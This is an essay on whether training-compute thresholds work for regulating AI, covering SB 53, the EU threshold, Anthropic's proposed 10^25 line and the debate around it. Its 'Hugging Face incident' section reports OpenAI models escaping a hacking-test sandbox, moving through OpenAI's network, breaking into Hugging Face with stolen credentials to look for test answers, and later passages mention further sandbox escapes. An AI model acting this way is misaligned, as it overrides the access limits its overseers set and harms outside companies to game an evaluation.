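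If this is right, a small developer can't assume that the frontier's rate of improvement applies at its own budget. But the extrapolation is highly speculative. Epoch AI points out that it runs about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and that the experiments leave out better data and post-training, which may explain much of the recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs look fairly similar. Cleaner data, and data generated by other models, could account for a good part of the difference.

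*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large runs so far, but suggests that developers with a fixed amount of compute might find methods that suit small runs. A legal threshold could give a company the same incentive.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Distillation saves compute because the student model learns a skill from the teacher's worked examples instead of from raw web text. The student's ability then depends partly on compute used for the teacher, which the student's training total may not include.

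However, distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Epoch AI notes that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation can reproduce the known abilities with less compute but doesn't let another run of 10^25 exceed them. Regulators should therefore still get some warning from the large models, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

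Reinforcement learning after pre-training weakens the link between training compute and ability in another way. Since September 2024, developers have used it to teach models to reason at length before answering, often on math or programming problems where a computer can check the answer. The state laws count this compute, but each operation has added much more ability than an operation of pre-training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

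OpenAI's models are the clearest case. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February, and still outperformed it. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let them cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million and get an equally capable model.

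At Heim and Koessler's prices, the larger budget would pay for 2.9 × 10^26 operations and the smaller one for 3.1 × 10^25. Changing the method alone would therefore move a model of the same ability from well above the American threshold to well below it, though the model would still exceed the European one.

The real totals are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 10^26, around a fifth of Grok 4's compute. That is too close to the American threshold for anyone outside OpenAI to say which side GPT-5 is on. Epoch AI had earlier inferred from test scores that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25, which is too low if GPT-5 used 10^26 and GPT-4.5 used more.

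Epoch AI thinks OpenAI, with competitors close behind, lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute, after which developers would need bigger totals again. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this without published compute figures.

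### Ability bought when the model runs

Inference compute is harder to cover with a threshold, because most of it is used after training ends. A reasoning model can improve its answers by writing out a longer chain of steps, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best result. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the finished network of the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it chose moves without searching ahead. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far beyond any human.

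Ord cites estimates that, for language models, ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Four such increases, or 10,000 times the inference compute, would equal 81 to 10,000 times the pre-training compute. In Ord's hypothetical example, which falls within that range, a model trained with 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with 10^27. Current techniques often reach a plateau that extra compute can't break, but companies keep pushing it back. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

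Serving millions of customers this way would be too expensive, but someone planning an attack may need good answers to only a few questions. Scher cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Spending a thousand times as much on one exploit would cost about $24,000. A regulator that looks only at training compute cannot tell how much ability a user can buy afterwards.

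Ord doesn't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds. Large models benefit from inference compute too, and the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of compute for both training and inference.

### Why large developers might still come first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) made that reply more fully in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Heim also co-wrote the main defense of compute thresholds. They describe performance as the result of two conversions, from dollars to operations and from operations to performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Critics of thresholds tend to mention only the access effect.

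If training methods become three times as efficient, a company using 10^25 operations can do what used to take 3 × 10^25, and one using 5 × 10^26 can do what used to take 1.5 × 10^27. If a dangerous ability would have needed 10^27 operations under the old methods, only the larger company can now develop it. The smaller company will need several more improvements to do the same, and by then the larger one will be able to do more.

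Pilz and colleagues describe how this could fail. If performance hits a ceiling, the leader stops improving and everyone else catches up. If a developer publishes its model's weights, or somebody steals them, others get the ability without training a model themselves. Some dangerous abilities may also appear first in small specialized models, such as those used in biology. But leading companies keep many of their discoveries secret and increase their spending faster than anyone else, which should widen their lead. Gundlach and colleagues strengthen this case, because methods that work best at large scale help the largest developers most.

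The argument therefore supports watching the biggest spenders, "at least for a time", and using the delay before an ability spreads to prepare defenses. It doesn't show that one threshold can stay in place indefinitely.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

The ability scores from Ho, Denain and colleagues allow a rough test. On their scale, the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. The reasoning models' scores come from settings that permit long reasoning.

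| Model | Ability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5; perhaps 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| o3 | 2.51 | Probably under 6.3 × 10^25 |
| o3-mini | 2.29 | Probably under 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | About 1.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | More than GPT-5 |

Training compute is a poor guide to how these models rank. Grok 4, the largest known training run, ties with o3, which probably used about an eighth as much compute. GPT-4.5 comes last. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw that as a disaster.

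The figure for o3 comes from Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI observed that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which by its estimated total is 6.3 × 10^25. So for much of that period, the American threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the best models, while a threshold of 10^25 would have caught nearly all of them.

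The idea that new abilities appear first in the largest individual training runs has held up badly. But Pilz and colleagues wrote about large compute investors, and that version of the claim has held up much better. The ten best models were within about 0.2 of each other on the ability scale, or some four months of progress, and they came from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI that spend heavily on compute. While OpenAI's final training run shrank, its spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The compute had moved into experiments, which no training threshold counts. I think this is better evidence for Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company than for a threshold at any particular number of operations.

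Other developers have caught up quickly. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek came close to matching it with R1, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train before reinforcement learning. A regulator that had found something dangerous in o1 would have had four months to act before the release of a comparable model whose training compute was far below both thresholds.

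The pattern probably continued for a while. In February 2026, Epoch AI observed that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Too little information is public about the models released since then to tell whether the pattern still holds.

### Measuring effective compute

A law could try to adjust for better methods by using effective compute, which multiplies the operations a developer used by the efficiency of its methods relative to a baseline. If methods become nine times as efficient in two years, a run of 10^25 operations two years from now will have an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 relative to today's methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold.

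Effective compute is a reasonable way to think about progress, but it is a bad basis for a statute. Ho's interval for efficiency gains is twofold to fiftyfold a year. After two years, methods would be between 4 and 2,500 times as efficient, so a threshold of 10^26 effective operations could mean anything from 2.5 × 10^25 real operations down to 4 × 10^22, a range too wide for a company to plan around.

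The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that one sequence of modern models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against the older LSTM architecture, and not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Companies also use different methods and keep them secret, so no single public rate would be fair to all of them. A regulator would have to test a company's models to find out how efficient its methods are, and could then use the test results directly.

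A simpler adjustment is to lower the threshold every so often. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds will have to fall as dangerous models need less compute to train, and that this will eventually stop working because the training will fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^23 in a little over six years, or in three years if it falls tenfold a year. About 100 H100 chips can perform 10^23 operations in a month, and a government can't keep track of every cluster that small.

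### Tests and inference budgets

Ord considers a two-part threshold. It would cover every model above 10^26 operations of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it to make heavy use of inference compute. Leading developers now train nearly all their models to reason, so the lower figure would soon be the threshold in practice. It would cover DeepSeek-R1, as intended, but it could also cover many startups, which can afford a run of 10^24 operations. Ord admits that the rule would be more complicated and would make the threshold less clear, when clarity is its main merit.

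Tests of what a model can do apply regardless of how it gained its abilities, so a distilled model and a very large one get the same treatment if they can do the same things. A regulator could set a threshold on a scale that combines test results into one score, like that of Ho, Denain and colleagues, but that score hides specialties. They found that Claude models did better at coding and worse at tasks involving images than their overall scores predicted. A model with a mediocre overall score could similarly be dangerously good at biology.

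Scores also depend on the prompt, the tools a model can use and its inference compute, so a law that relied on tests would have to specify a compute budget. Too low a budget would repeat the mistake of the training threshold by passing a model that becomes dangerous with more inference compute. Testing at several budgets, each ten times the last, would be safer because it would show whether the score was still rising at the highest one. But such testing quickly becomes expensive, and developers would still need an earlier signal that a planned training run was likely to fall under the law.

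The EU can move in this direction more easily than California. Ord points out that the AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities, and that the EU's code of practice tells developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk. Under California's SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as a frontier model, regardless of its test results, unless the legislature amends the law.

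## 2026: the dispute over lowering the line to 10^25

In June 2026, one of the companies that the state laws were written for proposed a lower threshold. Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework*, addressed mainly to the US federal government, that would cover any developer meeting two conditions:

- It develops AI models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

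The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. It matches the European Union's, but the EU applies its threshold to companies of any size. The $500 million revenue threshold is the same as the states'. Ball and Ramakrishnan had instead used $1 billion of research spending in their sample statute. In an earlier post, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, the company had mentioned a revenue cutoff of about $100 million and invited startups to comment on the numbers.

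Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI, whereas SB 53 counts revenue from any business. This difference and the spending test make the proposal stricter than SB 53 for some companies and looser for others, as five hypothetical companies show.

| Company | 10^25 with no size test | Anthropic's June test | SB 53's upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in revenue that spends $60 million a year on AI; largest model 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
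| AI lab with $5 billion in AI revenue; largest model 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Startup with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research; largest model 3 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Not covered (basic duties only) |
| Manufacturer with $20 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, that spends $300 million a year on AI research; largest model 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
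| Small company with $50 million in revenue; largest model 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic bases its numbers on its current understanding of "training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but doesn't show how it got from there to 10^25. The 10^26 threshold was meant to catch the next generation of models, whereas Anthropic's is meant to mark where danger begins, so it need not rise with the largest training run. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Until then, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

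In Anthropic's proposal, the compute threshold mostly determines which companies are covered. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would have to publish a system card, a separate document on a new model, only if the model was materially more capable than its earlier models in one of four risk areas, or had materially weaker safeguards. The areas are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it fears that automated AI research could amplify the other three risks. Tying system cards to capability and safeguards rather than compute would close a gap in SB 53, under which a large developer can release a capable model below 10^26 without a transparency report.

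The older argument over whether to count compute at all also resurfaced that month, in an exchange between Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI. The exchange linked to Transformer's 2024 essay, which defends compute thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. That defense is weaker at 10^25, because a run of that size cost only about $3 million by late 2026 if rental prices have fallen as fast as chips have improved since Heim and Koessler's estimate. Anthropic's proposal spares small companies mainly through its dollar figures.

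### The Hugging Face incident

In July, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected the environment to the outside, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. From there they got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, among other methods. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that the answers to the test might be there. Hugging Face described the break-in on July 16. The California State Assembly dates OpenAI's statement to July 21.

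SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state, for reasons unrelated to the compute threshold. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

A legal summary on LexBlog points out that developers don't have to report incidents involving models that don't qualify as frontier models. The compute threshold could therefore still have mattered if someone had been hurt. OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as a more capable model it had not yet released. Outsiders don't know whether either was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

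Anthropic's June proposal would probably not have required a report either. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, except in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior. A regulator could argue that a hacking test isn't designed to make a model attack its own developer's network. But it would also have to show that the models had used deception against OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a threshold of 10^25, or even 10^20, would have left the public just as dependent on the two companies' willingness to disclose what happened.

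The incident is therefore poor evidence for lowering the compute threshold, but much better evidence for changing what companies have to report. Governor Newsom moved in that direction on September 18, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and notes that it revived the idea of a "kill switch" from SB 1047.

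### The leaked bill and Sacks's objection

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to a summary by 24/7 Wall St., the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. The summary includes no company-size condition. The draft would apply to perhaps ten companies if it kept the June size test, but could apply to dozens without it.

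AI safety advocates attacked the draft first, and for other reasons. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports they objected that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously hurting more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They also thought the rules for independent evaluators were too weak. They preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July.

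The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and this affects which companies have duties. If it overrode those rules for every developer but applied its own duties only to companies above the June size test, a small frontier developer in California would lose its basic duties under SB 53 and gain no federal ones, and the manufacturer in the table would lose its full duties. Some companies could therefore have fewer obligations than they have now, even though the bill's threshold is ten times lower. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

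David Sacks objected to the compute threshold itself. In an October 17 post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He raised the issue again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He added that large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers, so the rules might protect established companies from competition.

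He is right that 10^25 is no longer the frontier, if the frontier means the largest training runs. GPT-4 passed it in March 2023. Heim and Koessler wanted lighter duties at lower thresholds, but Anthropic's framework combines a low threshold with outside evaluators, six-monthly reports and a security program.

But the objection holds only if a threshold should keep pace with the largest training runs. Anthropic's stated reason for 10^25 is that models of about that size may be dangerous, which could be true however large the biggest models get. To rebut this, Sacks would need evidence that models between 10^25 and 10^26 are harmless, or that the expected harm is too small to justify the cost of compliance. EconoTimes' account of his remarks includes no such evidence and no estimate of that cost.

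His prediction about Silicon Valley depends on the size test. Without one, he has a strong case. If chip rental keeps getting cheaper at the same rate, a run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $1 million by the end of 2029, which many startups could pay. The rules for counting compute could also bring more companies under the bill. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, which took well over 10^25 operations to train. If a startup that fine-tunes such a model were held to have developed a model that requires more than 10^25 operations, the bill could cover companies that have never paid for a large training run. Anthropic's scope provision in June didn't address this case.

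The June size test makes the prediction look exaggerated. To be covered, a company would need half a billion dollars in yearly AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget, and few people would call such a company small. The word "eventually" makes the prediction more plausible, because Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not, on the framework's wording, the spending figure, and AI budgets have been growing far faster than inflation. A startup that spends $100 million a year and triples its budget annually would pass $1 billion in just over two years. The test would then cover the most successful startups of each generation, which may be what a safety regulator wants.

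Europe has already tried 10^25 without a size test, and the French and German requests for a higher number support Sacks's worry. But an American company that offers a model above 10^25 in Europe has to meet the EU's duties anyway, so a similar federal law would add less to its costs than he suggests.

### California's November recommendations

California took a broader approach to scope than Anthropic did. On November 18 the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report that followed from Governor Newsom's September order. Newsom summarized it as calling for mandatory standards, wider incident reporting, state power to shut down a model in an emergency, and authority to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. His summary refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside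 platforms.

The most important recommendation for scope is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and have them undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Taken literally, this recommendation would make the 10^26 threshold irrelevant to the basic duties and address Newsom's earlier complaint about dangerous small models.

It would be expensive, though, because it would mean testing the thousands of models that Transformer wanted a threshold to exempt. Sacks's objection therefore applies more to California's recommendation, read literally, than to anything Anthropic has proposed. The summary also mentions independent oversight of "powerful" models, so the agency may have meant the testing for a narrower group. The legislature would have to define that group by compute, company size or tests of what a model can do.

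That could happen soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions in SB 53 is also due by January 1. The recent record gives some reason for caution about the result. A CSIS comparison running through June 2026 found that the states' most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

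Eight days before the state's report, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The guide lists early choices that Carnegie expects to shape California's approach for years, starting with which companies to cover. In Carnegie's view, the law is meant to produce evidence. Governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules, so SB 53 makes companies disclose what they know and gives the state ways to check it.

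If that is the purpose, whether the state would otherwise learn about a model matters more than how its training compute compares with the largest run's. A government would want evidence about a model that advances the frontier with 8 × 10^25 operations, but SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for it.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Another of its writers has joined the California office that receives incident reports. They worked on the report before they moved, so the moves don't discredit it, but they do show how few people write about who should be regulated and how readily the regulated companies hire them.

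### McCandlish's statement

In early December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and an author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. The disclosure was unusual because developers had almost stopped disclosing training compute.

If he is right, the 10^26 threshold has missed some of the world's best models for up to a year. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them or to report an accident with one of them, however serious. His statement also fits the earlier evidence from GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. If methods kept improving, one would expect a 2026 Claude model to outperform Claude Opus 4 with less training compute.

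McCandlish named no models, however, and the word "most" isn't very informative, because AI companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and the small ones would be below 10^26 under almost any training method. The most important part of the claim, that some models below the threshold advanced the frontier, is also the vaguest, because a model can be the best in the world at programming, or the best for its price, without being the most capable overall.

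He also didn't say how he counted training compute. A Claude model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be below 10^26 if he counted only pre-training. California counts both, so the model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26 and it would be a frontier model there. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data could make a similar difference. He may well have used California's definition, since Anthropic must apply it to its own models.

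Distillation is another possibility. If a smaller Claude learned from Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld in the spring, or from another large model, the new ability first appeared in the larger model, possibly above 10^26. A regulator watching the largest runs could then still have had some warning, because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If the smaller models reached the frontier without learning from a larger one, the regulator would have had no such warning, and the case for 10^26 would be much weaker.

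Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since the statement supports its own proposal. But the proposal would also give Anthropic new legal duties for models that California's law doesn't cover, so the statement is not purely self-serving. The company could settle the doubts most simply by publishing itemized figures, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

Sacks and McCandlish may both be right about the facts. Some company may have trained a model with 10^27 operations, although the largest run outsiders know of, Grok 4, used about half that. Other companies may have matched or beaten that model with a tenth as much compute. Sacks's figure would then describe the models trained with the most compute, and McCandlish's some of the most capable ones. In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that these were the same models, and both the American and the European thresholds relied on that assumption.

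### Who is above each threshold

The best public count of developers above 10^25 is still Epoch AI's list from May 2025, which has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia would almost certainly pass the June size test. ByteDance and Huawei probably would too, if an American law applied to them. Inflection and Mistral are doubtful, and so is Aramco, because its enormous revenue comes from oil. The size test therefore removes perhaps four of the 12 developers.

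The dollar figures would exclude a much larger share of developers later. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The developers on Epoch AI's list had an average of 2.75 models each, and at that ratio 165 models would mean 60 developers. The real number could be lower, because the same large companies keep adding models, or higher, because runs of this size are getting much cheaper. In either case, most of the new developers would be small, and the dollar figures would determine whether the law applied to about ten companies or several dozen.

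Far fewer developers are known to have trained a model above 10^26. In the month after Newsom signed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold. The three that outsiders could identify came from xAI and Anthropic. On that evidence, lowering the threshold to 10^25 while keeping a size test would add six large developers: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei. The actual number would probably be smaller, because OpenAI and Google may well have crossed 10^26 without disclosing it.

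For companies already covered, the lower threshold would mainly bring in more of their models. It would have caught o3 and, if McCandlish is right, most or all of the Claude models that California's threshold missed. These companies already have safety staff and evaluation methods, so each additional model should add only a modest cost. This is the strongest argument for 10^25, and it depends on keeping the size test.

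Even 10^25 would have missed DeepSeek-R1 and would leave out small specialized models, and it would need revision before long as training methods improve.
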